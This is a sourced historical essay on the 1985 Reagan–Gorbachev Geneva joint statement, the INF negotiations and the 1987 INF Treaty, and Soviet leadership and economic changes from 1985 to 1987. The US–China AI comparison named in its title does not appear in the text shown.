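# The 1985 Geneva summit statement and its path to the 1987 INF Treaty, with a comparison to US–China AI diplomacy

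## The missiles and the stalled talks before 1985

In November 1985 US President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared in Geneva that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The sentence had no legal force. Two years later they signed a treaty abolishing a class of nuclear missiles. The leaders of five nuclear powers repeated that sentence in January 2022, and no treaty followed.

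The Reagan–Gorbachev formula is a political declaration, which records what two leaders believed or intended. No parliament voted on it, it contained no numbers or deadlines, and either government could have dropped it the next day without breaking any law. A treaty creates obligations under international law, and in the United States it also needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (the INF Treaty) in Washington on 8 December 1987. The Senate approved it in May 1988, it entered into force on 1 June, and the two states then had three years to destroy 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021, *The INF Treaty of 1987*). The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, but had to give six months' notice first.

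### The missiles

The dispute began with the SS-20, a Soviet ballistic missile that entered service in 1977. An official American history, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (1988), gives its range as 5,000 km. Each missile carried three warheads that could hit separate targets and travelled on a mobile launcher, which made it hard to find and destroy. By January 1985 the Soviet Union had at least 396 launchers in service, with 1,188 warheads.

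An SS-20 fired from Soviet soil could reach any capital in Western Europe, but no part of the United States except Alaska and the Aleutian Islands. This limit on its range worried West Europeans as much as the warheads did, because NATO's defence rested on an American promise to use nuclear weapons, if necessary, on Europe's behalf. They feared that if the Soviet Union could devastate Europe while sparing American cities, a president might not put those cities at risk by firing back. Strategists called this fear "decoupling". Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, raised the problem in a London speech in October 1977. He argued that US–Soviet agreements on long-range missiles had weakened the American pledge and that the balance within Europe now needed attention.

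Moscow seems to have given these reactions little thought. In *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Savranskaya and Blanton cite Vitaly Kataev, a senior Communist Party defence official, who recalled that the defence minister and a few party secretaries for defence and industry had settled the matter. They consulted no outside experts, and the missile designers and factories pushed hard.

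The American missiles at issue came in two types, each with a single warhead. The Pershing II was a ballistic missile with a range of about 1,800 km that could reach a distant target in minutes. The ground-launched cruise missile was in effect a small pilotless jet that flew low for up to about 2,500 km and took hours to reach a distant target.

The missiles' flight time was disputed. Soviet officials and Western peace campaigners put it at five to eight minutes, while NATO's experts put it at 15 to 20. Gassert and colleagues attribute the gap to Soviet detection equipment, which could confirm a launch only after about ten minutes. NATO counted the whole flight, and the Soviet figure is close to the time that would remain after Moscow confirmed the launch.

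In those few minutes Soviet leaders would have had to decide whether the alarm was real, choose a response and get the order out. They feared a decapitation strike, in which a Pershing II could kill them first and leave their forces without command. American specialists replied that the missile lacked the range and accuracy for that. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, the Soviets never believed them, and Gorbachev later called the Pershing IIs "a gun pressed to our temple". West Europeans faced the same problem, since an SS-20 would also reach them within minutes. Short warning is dangerous even if nobody plans to attack, because it leaves little time to recognise a false alarm.

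### Deploying and negotiating at once

NATO's foreign and defence ministers agreed in Brussels on 12 December 1979 that the United States would station 108 Pershing II launchers and 464 cruise missiles in Europe, and would meanwhile offer Moscow talks on limiting such weapons on both sides (NATO, 1979). West Germany was to host all the Pershing IIs and some of the cruise missiles, with the rest going to Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. The ministers presented the two parts of this "dual-track" decision as complementary. The Soviet Union had already deployed missiles and NATO had no land-based equivalent, so a commitment to deploy would give Moscow a reason to bargain. The ministers also required that any limits be equal, verifiable and confined to American and Soviet weapons.

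Reagan inherited this decision, and on 18 November 1981 he proposed the "zero option" for its negotiating half. The United States would cancel its planned deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and the older SS-4s and SS-5s. This would leave the two sides equal, but only the Soviet Union would have to scrap working missiles, hundreds of them. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) compared the offer to trading "a bucket of ashes for a bucket of diamonds". The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, that he could not believe Reagan was serious.

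There is evidence on both sides of that question. At a White House meeting the month before, the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had predicted that Moscow would "certainly reject" the idea and leave the Americans looking like the good guys, according to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter from a biography of Nitze. The journalist Strobe Talbott argued in 1984 that the administration had never wanted a deal at all. The historian Beth Fischer, writing in the volume by Gassert and colleagues, thinks Reagan meant it, because he detested nuclear weapons and did not accept that threats of mutual destruction could keep the peace for ever. Weinberger and Reagan may have backed the same proposal for opposite reasons. Once it was public, the motive mattered less, because Washington could hardly refuse its own terms if Moscow accepted them.

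For the time being, Moscow did not. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984* describe the main offers of the next two years as follows.

| Offer | American missiles | Soviet missiles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero option, November 1981 | None | None, worldwide |
| Opening Soviet position | In effect none, because British and French forces would count towards NATO's quota of 300 missiles and aircraft | Part of a Soviet quota of 300 missiles and aircraft in Europe |
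| Informal "walk in the woods" plan, July 1982 | Cruise missiles only, no Pershing IIs | Far fewer SS-20s |
| American interim offer, March 1983 | Any number of warheads from 0 to 572 | The same number, worldwide |
| Soviet offer, October 1983 | None | About 140 SS-20 launchers in Europe, with 420 warheads |
| American offer, 15 November 1983 | 420 warheads | 420 warheads, worldwide |

Nitze devised the third of these himself. He proposed it to his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, while the two sat on a pile of felled trees outside Geneva. He had cleared none of it with the White House. Supporters of the zero option were furious, and the plan failed.

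By the autumn of 1983 both governments had proposed a limit of 420 warheads, but they remained far from agreement. The Soviet figure covered only Europe and the American one the whole world. More seriously, the Soviet offer allowed no American missiles. Moscow wanted its 420 warheads to balance the British and French forces, which by its own count also had about 420. This had some logic, since a French warhead would do as much damage to a Soviet city as an American one. But accepting it would have entitled the Soviet Union to match three countries at once, and left West Germany, which had no nuclear weapons, facing SS-20s with no American counterpart on the continent.

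Moscow also had a reason to wait, because every government due to host the missiles faced an election before they arrived. In the view of The Foreign Service Journal, the Soviet leadership was betting that at least some would drop out. Large peace movements in Western Europe had made stopping the missiles their main cause, and in October 1983 hundreds of thousands of people marched in Bonn and The Hague. The KGB tried to infiltrate these movements, but they were home-grown, and many of their supporters feared that the new weapons would make a nuclear war confined to Europe more likely. Schmidt's own Social Democrats put him under heavy pressure over the policy, which he had done much to start.

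On 22 November 1983 the West German parliament approved the deployment of the American missiles, and the next day the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, over the following year the Soviet Union began work on more than ten new SS-20 bases, moved shorter-range missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and sent missile submarines closer to the American coast. By the end of 1984 the United States had 54 Pershing IIs and 48 cruise missiles operational in Europe.

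### Missile defence enters the dispute

Reagan had opened a second quarrel on 23 March 1983, when he announced on television a research programme to find ways of shooting down ballistic missiles in flight, partly from space. It was soon named the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). He hoped it would one day make nuclear weapons useless. The speech surprised nearly everyone in his administration, including Nitze.

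SDI conflicted with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the two countries had agreed to leave themselves almost undefended against ballistic missiles. Each could keep a small ground-based system at a fixed site, but the treaty banned defences based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers. The reasoning was that if neither side could block a counterattack, neither could gain by striking first, and neither would need to build ever more missiles to get through the other's defences.

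On 7 January 1985, the American secretary of state, George Shultz, met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in Geneva. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985), Gromyko invited Shultz up an imaginary tower to see the world through Soviet eyes, and argued that a working missile shield would let the United States launch a first strike with impunity. Suppose a shield could stop 500 warheads. It would be nearly worthless against a full Soviet attack with several thousand, but it might be enough against the few hundred that had survived an American first strike. From Moscow's point of view, cuts in missiles would add to the danger, because they would bring the Soviet force closer to the number that the shield could stop.

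Shultz drew the opposite conclusion, saying that Gromyko's argument weakened as the number of offensive missiles fell and disappeared at zero. He was right about zero, but Gromyko was worried about the years before it, when both sides would still have missiles and one of them might have a shield. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, conceded that deploying defences while keeping offensive weapons could look like preparation for a first strike. He said the United States had no such plan and would talk to Moscow before deploying anything. Gromyko answered that the Soviet Union was being asked to rely on one person's word.

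They could not settle the matter by banning research either. Shultz argued that nobody could verify such a ban, because much of the relevant work, such as research in computing, also served other purposes.

Shultz (1985), in *Telegram From Secretary of State Shultz to the Department of State*, reported to Reagan the same day how Gromyko linked medium-range missiles in Europe to weapons in space. Gromyko reasoned that American missiles in Europe counted as strategic weapons because they could hit the Soviet Union, and that strategic weapons could not be reduced without a ban on weapons in space. He therefore demanded that all three subjects be dealt with together. This demand, known as the package, remained an issue in the talks for the next two years.

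### The agreement of 8 January 1985

Reagan had sent Shultz to Geneva with nearly the opposite instructions, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* reproduces. Shultz was to protect SDI and to keep INF and strategic arms separate in substance. Gromyko proposed three negotiating groups, on space, strategic arms and medium-range missiles, which would sometimes meet together and would produce a joint result. He allowed exceptions for agreements that did not depend on the unsolved problems. Shultz liked the structure but wondered why two governments would bar themselves in advance from signing an agreement they both wanted.

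They got past this with a word that each side read differently. The joint statement of 8 January announced talks on space and nuclear arms "with all the questions considered and resolved in their interrelationship". For Moscow, "interrelationship" meant no missile deal without a deal on space. Washington took it to mean that the subjects were obviously connected, but that each negotiating group could still reach its own agreement. Neither side misled the other. The record of that morning's meeting, in the Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron March 1985 (2)* (1985), shows Gromyko saying openly that the two governments attached different meanings to the term. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, who had served under Nixon and Ford, complained to the Los Angeles Times (1985) of "mushy compromise language". The language was vague, but that was useful because the statement only had to start negotiations. A binding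 treaty could hardly have left open whether one part of it depended on another.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was defending the treaty to the Senate, attributed the Soviet Union's return to negotiations to Western steadfastness over the deployments. Its own chronology points to a second cause, Soviet concern about weapons in space. In June 1984, Moscow proposed its first talks since the walkout, and they were to cover only space weapons. Gromyko also refused to call the new negotiations a resumption of the old ones, saying that space was now a problem and that American missiles in Europe had changed the situation. The Pershing IIs and SDI probably both helped bring him to Geneva, but it is hard to tell from the surviving records which did more.

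The talks opened in Geneva on 12 March 1985, the day after Gorbachev became Soviet leader. They were divided into three groups: INF, strategic arms (START), and defence and space. On arrival, the chief Soviet negotiator, Viktor Karpov, stressed the "inter-relationship" of the subjects. NZPA's *Moscow team arrives for Geneva parley* noted that the American statement left out space weapons. But during the first round, according to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Soviet negotiators indicated informally that they would carry out an acceptable INF agreement without waiting for the other two groups.

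## Geneva, November 1985: what the joint statement said and how it was written

Eight months after those talks opened, Reagan and Gorbachev met for the first time, also in Geneva, from 19 to 21 November 1985. No American president had met a Soviet leader since 1979. They issued a joint statement that covered subjects from strategic arms to cancer research and televised sport. The Reagan–Gorbachev formula comes first in its list of agreements, and both governments helped put it there.

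### Whose sentence it was

The English wording came from Reagan. In a radio address on 17 April 1982, he said that everyone who had governed America in the nuclear age had had to recognise that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Reagan Library, 1982). He told those protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you," but spent much of the address arguing against the nuclear freeze that many of them wanted, under which both countries would have stopped adding weapons. He said a freeze would perpetuate a Soviet lead and that America had to modernise its forces.

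The historian Lawrence Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* presents the sentence as part of a dramatic change in the administration's rhetoric, made under pressure from anti-nuclear movements at home and in Western Europe. Reagan may well have also believed it, but he first used it in a speech that called for more weapons, so the sentence alone was little evidence of what he would do. He repeated it in his annual address to Congress on 25 January 1984, recorded in Reagan's *State of the Union 1984* (2024).

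The idea of a joint declaration came from Moscow. In a letter of 12 September 1985, Gorbachev suggested that he and Reagan agree that nuclear war was inadmissible. Six weeks later, over breakfast at the American mission to the United Nations, his new foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, offered Shultz a draft. Under the draft, as given in the American record of the meeting, the Reagan Library's *Shultz/Shevardnadze Meeting in New York, October 25, 1985* (1985), both countries would accept as indisputable that they must prevent nuclear war and that such a war would have "no winners". They would therefore not seek military superiority or infringe each other's legitimate security interests in any other way.

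Reagan replied by letter on 31 October (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, 1985). He agreed with the idea but used his own wording from 1982, and said he had told Shultz to discuss the matter in Moscow the following week. He also warned that "overly vague or rhetorical language" had in the past raised expectations that the two countries could not sustain.

So Moscow proposed the declaration and Reagan supplied its English wording. The final text also kept the Soviet promise not to seek superiority, but it omitted the phrase about legitimate security interests and a passage naming the complete elimination of nuclear arms as the ultimate goal. The "security interests" phrase may have been dropped because Moscow could have quoted it against SDI, but the surviving documents give no reason. They also don't show when the Soviet side accepted Reagan's sentence, which could have been during Shultz's visit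 to Moscow on 4 and 5 November or as late as the last night in Geneva.

### What each leader wanted

Gorbachev wanted two promises from the United States and got neither. According to the National Security Archive's *To the Geneva Summit* (2005), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, he hoped Reagan would reaffirm SALT II, a 1979 treaty capping strategic arms, which the United States had signed but never ratified. He also wanted the United States to return to the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, which would in effect have ended SDI.

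Reagan had little room to compromise, even if he had wanted to. On the day he left for Geneva, hardliners leaked a letter from Weinberger warning him against any agreement to restrain SDI or continue SALT II, according to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*.

In his October letter, Reagan said he wanted to halve strategic arms, conclude a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles, and begin planning a joint transition from nuclear deterrence to missile defences. He also wanted progress towards settling the wars in Afghanistan, Cambodia, Nicaragua, Angola and Ethiopia. Shultz had explained the plan for these wars in New York. The warring parties would negotiate first, Washington and Moscow would then help to cut the flow of outside arms, and an international effort would rebuild the economies. Shevardnadze replied that the two countries could not become "international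 judges". The joint statement does not mention a transition to defences. On regional wars, the leaders agreed only that their experts should keep exchanging views.

The summit's main subject was SDI. *Reagan-Gorbachev Meetings in Geneva* (Matlock, 1985) compiles American records of nine conversations over two days, two of them at dinner. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Gorbachev warned on the first afternoon that if the United States built a missile defence, the Soviet Union would refuse to cut its strategic weapons and would respond with "a simpler, more effective system" of its own. Reagan promised that SDI would never serve a first strike. The next day he proposed that whichever country developed a workable defence should share it with the other. Gorbachev conceded that, on a human level, he could understand how the idea had "captivated the President's imagination",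 but he still wanted it stopped.

On 20 November Gorbachev told Reagan that he would accept a separate INF agreement, and deep strategic cuts as well, provided the United States did not develop strategic defences. Shevardnadze had attached no such condition when he outlined an interim INF deal to Shultz a month earlier. Under his plan, deployments would stop on 1 December. Within two years the United States would have 120 cruise missiles in Europe, and the Soviet Union would have as many warheads as the American, British and French forces combined. Shultz disliked many details of the Soviet proposals, but he welcomed Moscow's readiness for a separate deal and its acceptance that some American missiles would stay, which it had refused in 1983. Gorbachev reinstated the link between INF and strategic defences at the summit, where he could press Reagan on SDI in person.

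Two experienced diplomats later thought Gorbachev had negotiated badly. Matlock, then a White House adviser on Soviet affairs, called it a "strategic error" not to take Reagan at his word and press for a written promise to share missile-defence technology. Dobrynin thought Gorbachev had become "unreasonably fixated" on space weapons. The criticism has some force, because a written promise would at least have tested Reagan's sincerity. But Gorbachev had reason to doubt that a later president would honour it, and sharing the technology would not have removed his objection to weapons in space.

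### The night of 20 November

The two sides reached Geneva without an agreed draft of a final statement, but the Americans had prepared one. At the New York breakfast, Shultz had handed over a draft communiqué with many blanks in brackets, and Dobrynin remarked on its length. Shultz stressed that Washington might still decide against issuing a communiqué, and said that an argument over its language could be the "enemy of good discussions". The National Security Archive's statement that neither side prepared a draft therefore needs qualifying.

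The two sides had not yet agreed to issue a statement. The State Department's *Cold War* (1985) contains the record of the last formal session, on the afternoon of 20 November. Reagan opened it by summarizing the talks and reading a proposed joint text on the arms negotiations. Gorbachev answered that it would be "a distortion of the truth" to claim progress. Shultz then listed the options, which ranged from compiling everything the two sides had agreed on to issuing separate statements in separate places.

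Gorbachev said his side had wanted a communiqué but had dropped the idea when the Americans seemed uninterested. He did not want a mere list of minor agreements, which he thought nobody would understand. Reagan admitted the confusion might have been his fault. He disliked prearranged communiqués because at an economic summit early in his presidency, one leader had read out a "pre-cooked document" for the rest. American and Soviet officials had been looking for common language since 11:30 that morning, and the leaders now told their foreign ministers to take over.

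By the end of dinner the work was going badly. The State Department's *After dinner conversation between President Reagan and Mr. Gorbachev* (1985) records Shultz's complaint that the Soviet side was retreating from points it had already accepted and linking a civil aviation agreement to the one on cultural exchanges. Georgy Korniyenko, the first deputy foreign minister, replied that it was Shultz who had always wanted to link the two, and that the Americans had answered a Soviet compromise with 30 new points. Part of the quarrel was about whether Pan Am could make money on flights to the Soviet Union.

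Gorbachev said he would rather have no document than an "anemic" one, and both sides promised to keep their staffs working all night. Reagan said earlier summits had achieved little, and suggested that he and Gorbachev say "To hell with the past" and get something done. The gathering ended at 10:30.

Rozanne Ridgway, the American assistant secretary of state for European affairs, and Aleksandr Bessmertnykh of the Soviet foreign ministry then negotiated the text until about six in the morning, the time given in Shultz's memoirs. The ceremony was due to start at ten. The State Department's historians found no formal record of the session, so it is impossible to say who gave way on which clause.

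### The statement, clause by clause

Comparing Reagan's afternoon text on the arms talks with the final statement, as published by the Reagan Library (1985), helps show what changed overnight.

The security clause comes first. After the formula, the leaders recognised that any conflict between them could be catastrophic and stressed the importance of preventing any war, "whether nuclear or conventional". They then promised not to seek military superiority. Unlike the formula, which expresses a belief, this is a promise about conduct, but they did not define superiority or say how to measure it. A government that thinks it is behind can therefore build many weapons and still say it is only catching up, an argument Reagan had been making since 1982.

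The leaders then agreed to accelerate the nuclear and space talks. They restated the aims of the January agreement: preventing an arms race in space, ending the one on earth, reducing nuclear arms and strengthening strategic stability. They left out January's phrase about resolving all questions "in their interrelationship". Gorbachev had made plain that morning that he still wanted the questions resolved together, but the text allowed Washington to argue that talks on intermediate-range missiles could move ahead separately.

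On strategic arms, the leaders called for early progress on the principle of 50% reductions, "appropriately applied", but they still disagreed widely on the terms. In his September letter, Gorbachev had tied a 50% cut to "a complete ban on space attack weapons", according to the notes to *Letter From the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs (Ridgway)*. He also wanted to count American missiles and aircraft in and around Europe as strategic, as Gromyko had argued for the missiles in January. Shultz objected that this would limit weapons protecting America's allies while leaving the Soviet weapons aimed at those allies unrestricted. Reagan's afternoon text had tried to settle which weapons would count with "equal ceilings on specific comparable categories", but the final text left the question open.

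The INF clause was weakened even more. Reagan had proposed saying that there "will be a separate interim agreement" to reduce and limit the missiles, as a step towards eliminating them entirely. Such an agreement would have left some missiles in place. In the final statement, the leaders called only for progress on "the idea of an interim INF agreement", leaving out the word "separate" and the goal of elimination.

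The verification clause came through in better shape. Both versions provide for negotiating ways to check compliance alongside the limits themselves. Neither mentions inspectors.

The leaders also agreed to meet again "in the nearest future", and each accepted an invitation to the other's country. They left the dates to diplomats, although Reagan had said at the last session that he expected Gorbachev to visit in 1986 and would go to Moscow in 1987.

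In the most modest of these undertakings, the leaders agreed to have experts study the idea of nuclear risk reduction centres, but did not promise to build any. These centres are permanent offices through which governments can notify each other of missile launches and similar events, so that one side does not mistake a test for an attack.

The Soviet side's English version differs in places. *The Tribune*, a Canadian communist newspaper, printed a slightly edited copy under the heading *Geneva Summit* (1985). The American text says the sides "have agreed" that a nuclear war cannot be won, while the *Tribune* copy says they "are stating" it. The American wording suggests that the two governments had settled the point between themselves, whereas the Soviet wording suggests that they were declaring it to the world.

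The INF clause differs more importantly: in the Soviet version the interim agreement would cover "medium-range missiles in Europe", while the American text sets no geographical limit. The two governments had disagreed about whether to count SS-20s in Asia since the INF talks began in 1981, and each seems to have kept its position in its own version of the statement.

The Russian wording of the formula also seems to differ. In a resolution by the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, the leaders' understanding is that a nuclear war must never be "unleashed" and can have "no winners", according to a translation held by DTIC, a US defence document archive. That is close to Shevardnadze's October draft, so Moscow probably kept its own phrasing in Russian while Reagan kept his in English. The two versions mean nearly the same thing, but "fought" applies equally to both sides, while "unleashed"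 puts the emphasis on whoever starts a nuclear war. The Soviet Union, unlike NATO, had pledged not to use nuclear weapons first.

### What people made of it

At the closing ceremony, Gorbachev said the meeting had not solved the most important problems of the arms race, and that the agreements would prove their worth only in "concrete practical deeds". Reagan said the real report card would not come in "for months or even years".

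Gorbachev and Reagan described the summit differently at home. According to the National Security Archive, Gorbachev stressed the declaration against nuclear war and played down the quarrel over space weapons. Reagan presented the summit as a victory in which he had not yielded on SDI and had pressed Gorbachev on human rights. Both governments had the statement circulated as a UN General Assembly document, according to the Gorbachev Foundation's *Perestroika History. 35 Years Ago Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan Met* (2020).

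Some observers found little in the joint statement. The Los Angeles Times' *Agreements Reported on 5 Relatively Minor Issues* (1985) concentrated on cultural exchanges, education, consulates, air safety and fusion research, and treated the promise not to seek superiority as a repeat of earlier ones. In Moscow, critics complained that Gorbachev had come home empty-handed. The Soviet commentator Aleksandr Bovin welcomed the summit, but warned in his *Izvestiya* article *The Main Obstacle* (1985) that the "Geneva spirit" was "too ephemeral" a basis for forecasts. William Kashtan, who led Canada's Communist Party, was more pleased. He told *The Tribune* that the United States "was compelled to say" that nuclear war could not be won, although Reagan had been saying so for three and a half years.

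### What became of each clause

The agreements that can be traced took at least 22 months to bear fruit.

| Clause | What followed | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reagan–Gorbachev formula | No specific measure | – |
| No military superiority | No agreed test; both sides went on adding strategic weapons | – |
| Faster arms talks | Little sign of acceleration by May 1986, in Reagan's view; the INF Treaty came later | December 1987 |
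| 50% cuts in strategic arms | Agreed passages in a draft START treaty, then a signed treaty | December 1987; July 1991 |
| Interim INF agreement | No interim deal; a treaty abolishing the missiles instead | December 1987 |
| Verification | On-site inspection under the INF Treaty | December 1987 |
| Further summits | Washington, then Moscow, each later than Reagan had expected | December 1987; May–June 1988 |
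| Study of risk reduction centres | Agreement to open one in each capital | September 1987 |

The risk reduction centres have the clearest connection to the statement, in which the leaders asked experts to study the idea. On 15 September 1987 their governments agreed to set up the centres to exchange notices of ballistic missile launches. The INF Treaty later assigned them to transmit the data and notifications it required. The project was small and practical, and did not require either side to give up a weapon or settle the dispute over SDI.

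The summit clause also had a lasting effect. The IAEA's *Text of the Joint USSR-USA Statement Following the Summit Meeting in Moscow* (1988) opens by tracing the Moscow meeting back to the understanding Reagan and Gorbachev had reached in Geneva. But the two leaders had missed the original schedule. They held no Washington summit in 1986, and met that October in Reykjavik instead, which they had not planned in Geneva.

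The link to the 50% cuts is weaker. According to the State Department, the two leaders instructed their strategic arms negotiators in December 1987 to build on the reductions agreed at Reykjavik. The Geneva statement had endorsed the percentage, but the negotiators still had to decide which weapons to cut.

The months right after the summit are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the statement set the INF Treaty in motion. In the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, from early 1987, Reagan described his conclusion the previous May that the Soviets "had not followed up constructively" on the Geneva commitment to build on common ground, including by speeding up work on an interim INF agreement.

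On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe the limits in SALT II or in an expired 1972 agreement on strategic missiles. He could abandon SALT II by announcement because the Senate had never ratified it. He invited Moscow to join in "mutual restraint" in place of the limits. The two sides discussed his decision at a special session in July, and the Soviet Union declined the invitation. On 28 November the United States exceeded a SALT II limit by deploying its 131st heavy bomber equipped with cruise missiles, so a year after Geneva the two countries had fewer working limits on their arsenals than before.

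Reagan's account is not neutral, because he wrote the directive to set out Soviet violations of arms agreements and named those violations as his main reason for dropping SALT II. His complaint about INF also leaves out that in January 1986 Gorbachev had proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, and that Soviet terms on the European missiles had moved towards Reagan's zero option. Washington may have had good reasons to distrust the larger plan, but it is hard to say there was no follow-up at all.

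Still, the statement does not explain that movement. Washington had offered an interim INF deal in 1983, and Moscow had put forward its own version weeks before the summit, so the leaders in Geneva were recording an existing overlap. The treaty they eventually signed went further than the interim deal named in the statement. The National Security Archive gives more weight to what the leaders learned about each other in person. In its account, Gorbachev realised that SDI was a personal conviction of Reagan's, and Reagan saw that Gorbachev's fear of weapons in space was genuine. That is plausible, but it did not produce a quick agreement either. In the summer of 1986 the two governments had a promise to meet again and a study of risk reduction centres, but no INF deal.

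## Changes in Moscow, 1985–1987

Moscow gave up little by agreeing to the Reagan–Gorbachev formula, because Soviet leaders already believed it. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, traces agreement on the point within the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, to the détente of the 1970s. The Soviet guidelines for Geneva described the formula as the most Gorbachev could get from Reagan, but one of Reagan's advisers took it for "a major reversal of Soviet policy".

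The INF Treaty required much more. The Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, stop counting British and French weapons, and let American inspectors onto its bases. In 1983 it had been far from accepting such terms. Reagan had made the basic offer of zero on both sides in 1981, so changes in Moscow must explain most of the later agreement.

### New people

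A Soviet general secretary could do a lot through appointments. On 29 June 1985, less than four months after taking office, Gorbachev moved Gromyko, foreign minister since 1957, to the largely ceremonial post of head of state. Gromyko expected his deputy, Georgy Korniyenko, to succeed him, but Gorbachev chose Shevardnadze, the party leader in Georgia, who had almost no diplomatic experience.

*The Shevardnadze File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2014) compares two accounts of how the Politburo took Shevardnadze's appointment, the official minutes and the diary of Anatoly Chernyaev, then a senior official in the party's International Department. In the minutes, Gorbachev explains that he and Gromyko considered several candidates and settled on Shevardnadze together, and everyone agrees. Chernyaev heard from his boss, Boris Ponomarev, that the choice had astonished the other members and that Gorbachev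 had ignored Ponomarev and Gromyko's suggestion of a career diplomat. Chernyaev's account is second-hand, but Ponomarev had taken part in the argument, and the leadership had every reason to appear united in the official minutes.

Few people abroad expected much from the change. In the Los Angeles Times' *No Foreign Policy Changes Foreseen*, a Western ambassador said only that Shevardnadze would be "a fresh face in foreign affairs". Shevardnadze read mostly from notes when he first met Shultz, in Helsinki on 31 July. But once they were alone with their interpreters, he urged Shultz to move fast on arms control and indicated that Moscow would reassess its positions.

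Alexander Yakovlev, a former ambassador to Canada, became Gorbachev's other main ally. The day after his election, Gorbachev received a memorandum on Reagan that he had requested from Yakovlev. According to the National Security Archive, Yakovlev argued in it that a meeting with the president would serve Soviet interests and that Reagan's positions were less clear-cut than they looked. Yakovlev took charge of the party's ideology and propaganda and became a full member of the Politburo in June 1987. Chernyaev became Gorbachev's foreign policy assistant in February 1986, and Dobrynin returned from Washington to replace Ponomarev.

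These appointments gave Gorbachev a source of arms control advice outside the armed forces, which had held a near monopoly on it. The CIA's *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987), a secret assessment written two months before the treaty, describes a new arms control department in the foreign ministry and a similar unit in the International Department. Dobrynin recruited a general from the General Staff, the armed forces' planning body, to run the International Department's unit. Gorbachev could now check the military's technical claims.

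At a closed meeting in Minsk in July 1985, Gorbachev reportedly told the generals that the party ran the army, that the military budget would not grow between 1986 and 1990, and that the Soviet Union and the United States would both have to make concessions on arms, including on verification. The Soviet press never published the speech, and the CIA relied for its account on informants, some of whom probably meant their stories to reach Washington. But within weeks Gorbachev announced a halt to nuclear tests and offered to halve strategic arms, which is consistent with what the informants reported.

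Despite Gorbachev's appointments, most Politburo members were still independents who owed him little. The CIA had reports that Gromyko criticised him after Geneva for being too conciliatory.

### The economy and the defence burden

According to the CIA, Soviet economic growth fell from an average of 4% a year in 1966–75 to 2.3% in 1976–80 and 2.2% in 1981–84. Growth in military spending had already slowed, with purchases of weapons and equipment rising by only 1 to 2% a year from about 1976. The CIA calculated that if military spending had kept growing at its earlier pace, defence would have taken nearly 20% of national output by the mid-1980s.

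Nobody knew the military's true share. Foyen's *Report speculates on Soviet military spending*, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy* and an earlier CIA estimate give figures that differ by a factor of seven or more.

| Estimate | Defence as a share of Soviet output |
| --- | --- |
| Official Soviet budgets, 1970s and 1980s | Barely 2% |
| Soviet defence minister, March 1989 | 3% |
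| Gorbachev, May 1989 | 9% |
| Western specialists for the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, 1988 | Five to seven times the official figure, so roughly 10–14% |
| CIA, early 1980s | About 14% (United States: 7%) |
| CIA and the Pentagon's intelligence agency, 1989 | At least 15% |

Secrecy partly explains why estimates of Soviet military spending vary. Harrison (2003), in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?*, attributes the lack of good measures to a deliberate strategy of concealment. Gorbachev maintained some of this secrecy. In December 1988 he opposed publishing the size of his own military cuts because people would then learn how much the country had been spending.

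Better records would not have fully solved the problem. The real burden of a tank is whatever else the country could have made with the same steel and labour. In a market economy, prices give a rough idea of that. The CIA paper *Many Burdens of Defense* argues that the Soviet economy was so far out of balance that it was very uncertain what a sum in roubles meant. Still, even Gorbachev's 9% was more than the American share, and the Soviet Union was the poorer country.

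Politburo members knew the economy was in trouble, even without exact figures. In April 1985 they discussed cutting vodka production to fight alcoholism, and a deputy finance minister warned that this would damage the economy. The shops had little else to sell. After Geneva, Gorbachev told colleagues that the economic gap with the United States was holding back Soviet research and the country's ability to compete militarily. He wanted to replace a third of the country's industrial plant and equipment by 1990, and the new machines would have to come from the industries that made weapons.

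An INF agreement would not pay for this. The CIA estimated that even the much larger strategic missile and bomber forces took up only about 10% of Soviet defence spending, and factories take years to convert. The agency thought Gorbachev was trying to avoid future costs. Progress in arms talks gave him an answer to colleagues who wanted to match each American increase. He also had some time, because after heavy investment under Brezhnev, arms factories could keep delivering most of the weapons the military expected until 1988 or 1989.

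### "Reasonable sufficiency"

Soviet military thinking about nuclear war had changed before Gorbachev took power. Soviet war plans for Europe called for advances of 150 km a day. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, studies by a General Staff research institute in 1968 and 1972 found that troops on a nuclear battlefield could not advance even 50 km a day, and that most of them would die of radiation sickness. The planners could not say this openly because party doctrine held that socialism would win any war with capitalism, and official exercises continued to end in victory.

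At the party congress in February 1986, Gorbachev called for limiting military power to "reasonable sufficiency", an idea Brezhnev had raised in 1977 but not pursued. The Soviet Union would keep enough force to deter an attack but would not need to match its opponents weapon for weapon. That May, he reportedly told diplomats to worry less about numerical parity, since the country already had enough nuclear weapons to retaliate.

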